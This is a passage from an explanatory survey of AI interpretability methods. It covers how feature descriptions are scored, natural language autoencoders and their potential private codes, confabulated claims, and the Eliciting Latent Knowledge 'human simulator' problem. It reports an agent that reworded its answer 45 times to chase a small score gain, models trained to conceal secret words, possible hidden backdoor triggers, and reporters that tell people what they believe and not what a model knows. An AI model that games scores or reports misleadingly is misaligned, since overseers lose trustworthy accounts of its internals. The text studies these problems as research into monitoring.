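They then built their agent to correct these faults, and asked human interpretability experts to describe features using similar tools. They had scores for all three kinds of description for 27 features. The embedding score in the table compares texts using numerical representations of their meaning.

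| Source of description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one pass) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The human experts had written their descriptions to meet the five criteria, and Parkhamchuk and Payne considered them better than the automatic ones. But an automatic description could score much higher on detection. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%, while the human description scored 59%. The human description said that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

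That result is more likely due to the checker, Claude Haiku 4.5, misapplying the qualifications in the human's longer account than to errors in the account itself. The account includes "so far", so a checker that applied it properly should have accepted nearly every passage that it accepted under Delphi's description. Even if including "to date" was a mistake, random inactive passages would seldom contain that phrase. For another feature, a human account about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5% on detection, which is worse than guessing, although the researchers' manual tests had supported it.

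Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest why careful descriptions become complicated. The passages on which a feature is most active often look tidy, but over 98% of its activity is weaker and much messier. Someone who examines the whole range will add exceptions and conditions, which make the description more faithful but harder for a checker to apply.

The researchers also suggest that poor features could explain the scores. An autoencoder may split one concept across several features, mix several concepts in one feature, or leave gaps in a feature where a more specific one has taken over some cases. No short description of such a feature could score well, whoever wrote it. In support, they found that the best score any method achieved averaged 91.6% for features whose activity was concentrated on one token and 76.7% for the most diffuse ones. Each group had only five features, and the researchers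 call their results weak evidence that feature quality puts a ceiling on the scores.

Feature quality could explain why every method does badly on certain features, but not why two descriptions of the same feature score 97.5% and 59%. The study shows that a checker can fail to apply a description made entirely of familiar words. It doesn't prove that the human descriptions were better overall, because the researchers judged that by their own criteria and 27 features is a small sample.

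The scores also affected how the agent behaved. For one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its answer 45 times to gain 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used its tool for changing a feature's strength, because what it learned that way didn't raise its scores. As a result, it kept missing features about the model's next word, which made up roughly 15% of those the researchers looked at. For one of these, a human correctly wrote that the feature predicts words related to applications and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi described the preceding text and scored 85.5%. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several styles of description and keeping whichever scored highest.

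### High scores from random networks

A network starts with random internal settings, called weights, and learns by adjusting them, so before training it has learned no concepts. Researchers can run the whole procedure on an untrained network as a control, to see how much of a typical score depends on learning.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. They trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, then had Llama 3.1 70b describe 100 features from each autoencoder and score the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores were closest in the larger models.

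The researchers also ran a trained model after replacing each token's usual list of numbers with new random noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell to around chance. This second control helps explain the first, which used a random network. A random network has learned nothing, but it still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words. "The word 'Tuesday'" may be an accurate description of such a feature, and the checker would be right to approve it. Fresh noise removes even that link between words and activations.

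Heap and colleagues found further support for this in how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random networks, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The average score did not reflect this difference.

Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found more in a trained model than they would in a random one. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra, though the paper's title might suggest it. Earlier researchers had found that scores did distinguish trained from random single-layer networks. In work on chess, autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is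 a special case because many of its concepts are rare and correspond to single words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later used a more specific control, in which the language model was fully trained and the randomness was in the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and could move only a limited distance during training. The researchers scored 200 features with the same kind of test as in the A-and-B example, using 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones. The restricted autoencoder averaged 0.88, and an ordinary one averaged 0.90.

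This control is weaker than it looks. The activations came from a trained model, so even an arbitrary direction could pick up something the model had learned, and the directions could still shift a fair way towards something meaningful. When the researchers instead fixed at random which inputs would trigger each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Still, two quite different autoencoders differed by only 0.02, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model uses the features.

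*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a general statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. The paper proposes also running each interpretability method on a randomised copy of the network, and accepting a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result.

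The paper calls this a low bar, however, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. For the A-and-B feature, for example, "A" scores 98% on the random passages and a perfectly applied "A and B" scores 100%, a gap that a few errors could hide. Beating a random network would not help to choose between the two descriptions.

### Scores that do not depend on the description

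Part of a score may not depend on the description. Chen examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2. Nearly all the active passages were 17 tokens long, with the feature's strongest activity on the middle token. Ignoring the description and answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The AI checkers, which read the description, reached 0.838. Neuronpedia had not kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software, but a rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969.

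Simulation scores have a similar weakness, because a checker can get a good part of the score by telling very active passages from random ones, without knowing which words in a passage matter. For each neuron, OpenAI's published data lists the five passages that activate it most, followed by all the others. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five passages and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real values, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 was not shown the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule.

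Chen found little sign that the AI checkers used the middle-token shortcut, although only 16 test items per checker could have revealed it. Giving a checker the wrong description is a simple way to test whether it relies on the description. On passages that Chen cut at random points, so that the position of the activity was not a clue, a commercial model called Jev averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the words. On Neuronpedia's centred passages, it had averaged 0.478 for the same features. Chen did not find that the shortcut changed the ranking of the features, but the test covered 49 features and one checker, and Chen considers the question open.

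*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the rankings are unstable anyway. It varied four parts of the procedure that should matter little: the collection of text, the random choice of passages, the model that writes the descriptions, and the exact wording of those descriptions. Together, these affected the scores more than the autoencoder's design, which is often what researchers want to compare. For simulation scores on a small Pythia model, the random choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%.

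Average scores hid much of this. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new set of passages from the same text, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance, and the same was true of simulation. Detection was still the most stable method overall, and its scores changed little when a description was reworded. Fuzzing scores changed considerably with rewording, and the researchers advise against relying on fuzzing alone. A score from one draw of passages is therefore poor evidence for deciding whether to trust a particular description of a feature, even when the concept is familiar to humans.

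### A checker that lacks the concept

Suppose a describer correctly describes the A-and-B feature. It has no word for B, so it uses a long phrase with some comparisons and exceptions. The checker recognises A easily, but it has not encountered B before and has to rely on the phrase. The table shows the checker's expected balanced accuracy on the two earlier sets of passages if it judges B correctly 80% of the time, and if it can only guess.

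| Description and checker | 50 random inactive passages | 50 inactive passages with A but not B |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 98% | 50% |
| "A and B", checker right about B 80% of the time | 90% | 80% |
| "A and B", checker guessing about B | 74% | 50% |

On random passages, the correct description scores lower than the incomplete one in both cases. When the checker is uncertain about B, it rejects active passages that it would otherwise have accepted, and its accuracy on inactive passages barely improves because so few of them contain A. The human account of "so far" may have scored lower for a similar reason, and that account contained no words unfamiliar to the checker.

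A high score shows that the checker could apply the description to the test passages, but not that the description captures the whole concept. The score is more informative if the passages were difficult and the same checker fails with a shuffled description. A low score is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the description is wrong, that the feature mixes unrelated things, or that the checker lacks the concept. People who lack the concept cannot tell which explanation applies by reading the description.

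This biases an agent towards familiar ideas when it writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. If it tested "A" and "A and B" on random passages, it would keep "A". Harder passages can put the correct description, "A and B", ahead if the checker at least partly understands B, as in the middle row of the table. If the checker can only guess about B, no choice of passages will do this.

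## Checking a description by reconstruction

A checker that predicts a feature's activity has to understand the description first, so it tends to favour ideas it already has. Another test is to give a second model only the description and have it rebuild the activation. The reconstruction score measures how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Calculating the score only requires comparing two lists of numbers, so nobody has to know what concept they encode.

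In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a describer built around this test. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.

### A round trip through English

An NLA has two halves, both adapted from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation takes the place of one word, and it writes a description of that activation, usually a few short snippets of text. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers meant to match the activation. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA encodes an activation and rebuilds it, but its code is English text of up to about 500 tokens.

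Training aims to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is an activation, z is the description that the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor rebuilds from z. The double bars and the square stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of h and R(z). The average covers many activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. The researchers rescale every activation to the same length, so only its direction affects the distance.

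They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed h̄ would score 0.

Plain copies of the target model can't do either job. The verbalizer has never received one of these activations in place of a word, so it outputs nonsense. In some early runs without any preparation, the text became garbled even though FVE went up.

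The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and record the target model's activation at the cut. They show Claude Opus 4.5 the shortened text and ask what a language model would be "thinking about" there as it predicts what comes next. For a history of Korea that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote, among other things, that the rest of the name "Joseon Dynasty" had to follow. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude never sees an activation, so its summaries are guesses based on the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". After the warm start, FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

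From then on, the two halves train together without Claude's summaries. At each step the verbalizer describes a new batch of activations, and both halves update:

- The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression. It reads the new descriptions and adjusts its weights so that its guesses move closer to the real activations.
- The verbalizer's update is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. A description earns a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖², and the verbalizer adjusts its weights to make better-rewarded descriptions more likely. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of each activation and compares their rewards.

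A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start. The NLAs in the paper eventually reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27b, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end AI chips.

### Why nobody needs to know the concept

Anthropic chose reconstruction because its researchers don't know what an activation encodes, so they can't directly check whether a description of it is accurate. Other verbalizers learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, such as what language a text is in, but nobody could supply such answers for a concept humans lack.

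Reconstruction also seems to avoid the problem that made "A and B" score worse than "A" in the earlier example, because the reconstructor keeps learning alongside the verbalizer. If the verbalizer regularly uses an awkward phrase when B is present, the reconstructor can learn which activations go with that phrase, even if it couldn't interpret it at first. Leaving out B would then make the reconstruction less accurate, as long as B noticeably changes the activation.

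An NLA's descriptions can also reveal things that researchers had not thought to look for, even when the concept is familiar. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

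### Swapping the sentences

The reconstructor's ability to learn new meanings is also the method's main weakness. Suppose a model has only two activations, h₁ = (1, 0) when it reads about a trial and h₂ = (0, 1) when it reads about baking. An accurate verbalizer writes "This text is about a trial" for h₁ and "This text is about baking" for h₂. The reconstructor turns the trial sentence into (0.96, 0.28) and the baking sentence into (0.28, 0.96), so the squared error for each activation is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from either activation is 0.5, so

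FVE = 1 − 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.84

Now suppose the verbalizer swaps the two sentences. The table shows what happens to h₁, and the results for h₂ mirror it.

| | Description of h₁ (trial) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | "This text is about a trial" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Only the verbalizer swaps | "This text is about baking" | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.44 | −1.88 |
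| The reconstructor learns the swap | "This text is about baking" | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 0.84 |

Once the reconstructor has learned the swap, every description is false and the score is the same as before. This works for any number of sentences. Let S be any rule that replaces each description with another and can be reversed. If the verbalizer applies S to everything it writes and the reconstructor reverses S before reading, then

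R(S⁻¹(S(z))) = R(z)

and the loss does not change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this, and note that their objective does not require a description to be readable or to have any relation to the activation's content.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares NLA training to the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In such a game, a speaker observes a situation and sends a signal, and a listener who sees only the signal has to act. Both do well if the action suits the situation. A signal means whatever the two players have come to use it for, and a different convention would have worked equally well.

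What favours the accurate convention over the swapped one is the warm start, together with the penalty for drifting from it. The warm start teaches both halves to use English in roughly the normal way. To get from there to the swapped version, they would have to change in step, since the score collapses if only one of them does. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single activation it is

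penalty = Σ V(z) × ln[V(z) / V₀(z)]

where V₀(z) is the probability that the verbalizer would have written z just after the warm start, V(z) is the probability that it writes z now, and the sum is over all possible descriptions. Suppose that after the warm start it wrote the trial sentence for h₁ 99% of the time and the baking sentence 1% of the time. Keeping those habits costs nothing, and reversing them costs about 4.5.

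But the penalty discourages departures from whatever the verbalizer learned in the warm start, even if it was wrong. If Claude's summaries had described trials as baking, switching to the accurate sentence would incur a penalty of 4.5. The penalty also does little to prevent errors where the verbalizer was unsure. If it was equally likely to name either of two kings after the warm start, the penalty for always naming the wrong one would be ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as for always naming the right one.

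Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that the text describes it. For example, a museum's inventory number identifies a painting without describing what it shows.

### Looking for a private code

The swapping argument shows that an NLA could get a high score while using words in a private sense, but not that real NLAs do so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by rewriting the descriptions and measuring the effect on FVE. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points, and translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

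Denamganaï tested one of the open NLAs, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using paraphrases written by a model that wasn't involved in its training. The typical paraphrase damaged the reconstruction 2.1% as much as substituting the description of a different activation. Denamganaï had predicted a much larger effect. Scrambling the words did 15% as much damage as the substitution, so the reconstructor relies somewhat on word order.

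Paraphrasing a description can expose a code that depends on the exact wording, but not a consistent swap of meanings. A reconstructor that had learned to associate baking with trials could still rebuild the activation for a text about a trial if someone paraphrased "This text is about baking" as "The passage concerns making bread".

Editing experiments are better evidence against a swap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended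 it with "mouse" or "house" instead. If "mouse" had only a private meaning shared by the two halves of the NLA, there would be no reason for the word to appear in the poem.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for an odd number but hinted in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state behind the description influenced the model's choice, but they object to calling it a belief, because editing a representation of the instructions or a mere disposition towards certain outputs would have the same effect. Their objection is fair, but "reward" and "penalty" still seem to have had roughly their usual meanings.

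Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also report encouraging results. They added and subtracted activations to form analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Most of the NLA's descriptions named the expected word, and few mentioned the subtracted one. The researchers also studied models trained to conceal a secret word. When they gave the NLA the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, the NLA's descriptions revealed the word in most cases.

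However, private codes can develop. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so the correct description of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. One of these codes used the value of a template blank that appeared later in the text than the activation, so the activation could not have encoded it.

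Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by using a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. In the blanks affected by codes, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still mattered, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. These were toy systems, and nobody has found codes on this scale in a full-sized NLA.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

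False details are a much more common problem than private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 into claims and check each one against the text the model had been reading. The text supported 64% of the claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. If a passage was about a historical dynasty, for example, the description might name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentioned.

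When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. This difference could push the verbalizer to drop false claims during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The difference was also too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so repetition was a better clue.

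Dingeto tried replacing claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. In the descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. When Dingeto used a similar method on a topic that the activation was known to encode, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist of a description.

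Denamganaï measured the same weakness by using the reconstructor to choose between two descriptions. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, and the one whose activation was closer to the real activation counted as its choice. When the alternative described a different conversation, the reconstructor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. That result comes from 35 conversations and is statistically compatible with guessing.

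The reason is partly geometric. The reconstructor's guess was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one claim increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to a false detail.

However, Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. If many of their claims were already false, some of the comparisons were between two false claims, and no judge could have done well on those. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor tells true claims from false ones.

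All these studies checked claims against the input text, which anyone can read without an NLA. They did not check claims about what the model was planning or believed, which matter most to an auditor. Reconstruction may be a better or worse test of those claims.

### Starting from false descriptions

If the meaning of an NLA's words depends on the warm start, a bad warm start should lead to bad descriptions, even if the final score is good. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this in July 2026 by training several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) discusses their study.

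Training can evidently remove irrelevant material from descriptions. In one version, every summary ended with a line from the Roman senator Cato, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this line to every description but stopped within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. In another version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city.

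It was much worse at removing false claims that were related to the text. For a third version, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. The table compares the resulting NLA with a normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

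| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same score, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful while its score rose.

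The false descriptions still contained some accurate information, so this isn't quite the case the swapping argument describes. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it was meant to make only false claims, and these NLAs rely heavily on the last word. When Zhang and Turner trained one on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, it still reached 0.67. The false claims also tended to stay close to the subject, and the reconstructor may have learned which kinds of falsehood go with which kinds of text.

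A later experiment started the NLA very differently, with the verbalizer trying to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. This NLA also scored 0.67, about the same as a normal NLA trained alongside it. Its verbalizer wrote imitations of the original passage that were often right about the general subject but wrong about the details. The trial was quick, but it supports the view that many different ways of writing can get nearly the same score.

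Zhang and Turner used one small, fairly old model, with a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for it. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes supported, but its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A larger model may make a better verbalizer, but we could not have learned that from its reconstruction score.

### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's procedure on three open models and found that confabulation got worse as reconstruction improved. Their index of false or unsupported claims and writing faults had a correlation with FVE of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12b and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in contrast, had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in their Claude NLAs. The difference could come from the models, the training data or the AI judges, and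 nobody has yet determined which.

Given only a description from one of Anthropic's released NLAs, a judge model could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet more than three-quarters of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. A description can evidently contain enough clues to identify a passage even if most of its claims about the passage are unsupported or wrong.

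Lek and colleagues also found a kind of accurate information that the usual training does not reward. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability, and the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This is true, and it rules out half of the possibilities. But for activations of length 1, the smallest average error that the reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no description at all. This matters for a concept that has no name, because a partial description may be the best that the verbalizer can offer.

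An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could equally have come from "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now identifies it as "right" and earns a reward. The table shows the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted under each method.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Lek and colleagues' rerun | Flow-NLA |
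|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12b | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | not available | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful as the others for answering questions about the text. The improvement is real, but most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues warn that the new reward does not guarantee truth either.

Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model instead. Researchers choose facts in advance and train the model to keep them in a form that a simple probe can read from its activations. They can then compare the verbalizer's claims with the probe's readings. Even when an adversary rewrote descriptions to combine false claims with a high reconstruction score, the probe's readings distinguished true claims from false ones well. But researchers have to know which facts to choose, so the method cannot help with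 a concept that nobody has thought of.

### A phrase that only the reconstructor understands

For an alien concept, the warm start cannot supply the right words, because Claude's summaries would contain an approximation at best. The verbalizer and reconstructor might still converge on a phrase for it during training. Suppose they came to use "a formal tone" for B, the unnamed half of the earlier A-and-B feature. The phrase would raise the score by helping the reconstructor, and the NLA would in a sense have coined a term for B. But a person reading the description would take the phrase to mean an actual formal tone.

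Dingeto's independent reconstructor would not solve this problem. It would misread "a formal tone" as a person would, and the reconstruction would get worse. The same would happen if the phrase were a meaningless code that the pair had happened to adopt, so researchers could tell that the pair was using the words unusually, but not whether the words referred to a real concept.

Leaving a concept out of the description might also barely lower the score. If B accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, omitting it lowers FVE by about 0.01, half the gap Zhang and Turner found between normal and false NLAs. Even an NLA with an FVE of 0.8 fails to recover a fifth of the variance, and the concept could be in that fifth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model encodes some information, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, in a form it cannot put into words.

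So far, reconstructors have not worked well as general-purpose checkers either. Neuronpedia, which hosts NLAs in a collaboration with Anthropic, used a reconstructor to score feature descriptions written by other systems. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, which was then compared with the feature's own direction. The scores were almost always very bad. Neuronpedia suspects the comparison is flawed, because a single feature's direction may look quite different from a complete activation.

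Editing a description and watching what the model does is a more independent test, but it works best for concepts that people already have. Anyone can see whether a line of verse ends in "mouse". If researchers edited the phrase for B, the model's behaviour might well change, but they could only tell whether the change was right if the description had led them to expect something they could recognise.

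## Do AI describers inherit human vocabulary?

A checker can only judge the descriptions it is given. If no describer could write the right description of an alien concept, better scoring would not help. A simple argument suggests that none could:

1. A describer's words, and the distinctions it draws with them, come from human text.
2. A description conveys only what those words can express.
3. Those words cannot express an alien concept.
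4. A describer that meets an alien concept will therefore leave it out or replace it with the nearest human concept.

If this is right, readers would get no warning, because replacing a strange idea with a familiar one makes a description easier to read. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers are already biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks, so they may be slow to question a familiar label. But each premise is only partly true.

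### Words from people, distinctions from the target

Describers get their words from people, since they learn to write by predicting human text. They can also pick up habits from the text used to prepare them for the task. The NLA verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained started with summaries written as short paragraphs under bold headings, and they kept using that format long after this warm start had ended.

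A describer's distinctions may not all come from human text. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it begins with whatever concepts the target has, including any that humans lack. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for descriptions that help rebuild the activation, whether or not a person would have drawn the same distinctions.

Some evidence suggests that a copy can learn to put into words what the original does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They chose three facts about a writer that help a model predict text but that a chat assistant has probably not learned to state: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the text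 itself or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations that the text had produced. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions.

However, all three facts have ordinary names, so the verbalizer only had to find existing words. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was also far more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone. The experiment shows that a describer can extract knowledge the target does not state unprompted, but a stronger model could infer that knowledge from the text.

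### New meanings from old words

A description can express something that no single word in it expresses. Goodman defined "grue" using only "green", "blue" and a date. There are also very many possible descriptions, even short ones. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verbalizers Anthropic released for open models write about 130 tokens per activation and at most 150. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, sequences of 150 tokens. But there may be no sequence whose ordinary meaning fits the concept, and a describer can fail to find one even if it exists.

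Hewitt and colleagues argue that even when a long description exists, its length is a problem. People without the word "house" would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and they could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This could matter a great deal for a model whose alien concepts build on one another, since every missing word would make the next description longer.

Whether human words can express an alien concept also depends on how completely people lack it. A phrase can convey an unnamed concept, but words cannot fully express wordless or unlearnable ones. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that describers will omit or replace some alien concepts, and nobody knows how many.

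Omission and replacement can also be hard to tell apart, because the nearest human concept may be true as far as it goes. Denamganaï offers a measure of how much a true description conveys:

I(c) = −log μ(c)

Here c is the description and μ(c) is the share of activations it is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so it conveys no information. Suppose the complete description, "A and B", is true of one activation in 64, while "A" alone is true of one in 16. With base-2 logarithms, "A and B" conveys 6 bits and "A" conveys 4. A describer that cannot express B can still convey two-thirds of the information, and everything it writes will be true, but it will omit the part that people did not already have.

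A describer could instead write that the activation contains something it cannot name. That would be more honest, but reconstruction training does little to reward such a general remark.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

A describer with all the right words might still learn to tell people what they already believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering.

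The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a part of the AI that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two different reporters this training might produce.

The direct translator converts the predictor's inferences into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of places such as the vault or the robber's pack. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of those places contains it.

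The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has computed. It calculates what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The table shows how the two would answer the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Correct label available for training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
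| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and nobody can supply reliable labels for cases like that. If people label 1,000 training videos correctly, both reporters have an error of zero, and the data give no reason to prefer either. If tampering fools people in 10 of the videos, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and still has an error of zero, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those 10, an error of 1%. Mistakes in the labels therefore push training towards the human simulator.

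This example requires no alien concepts, since "diamond" and "room" are ordinary words. Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to clear questions that people already understand. They call this the narrow version of the problem and argue that solving it may be enough to use powerful AI safely. A describer could therefore report a human belief instead of what the model knows, even when it has adequate vocabulary.

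Differences between human and machine concepts make the problem harder. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts society from "alien principles about memes and sociology", without representing what any individual believes or wants. To answer a question about one person's beliefs, a direct translator would have to work out how those principles apply to that person. A human simulator could skip the translation, because it only has to predict what people would say. Christiano and colleagues call this gap an ontology mismatch, and they worry most about messy versions in which the AI's way of thinking does not resemble anything people would recognise as a concept.

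### Can training be made to prefer the translator?

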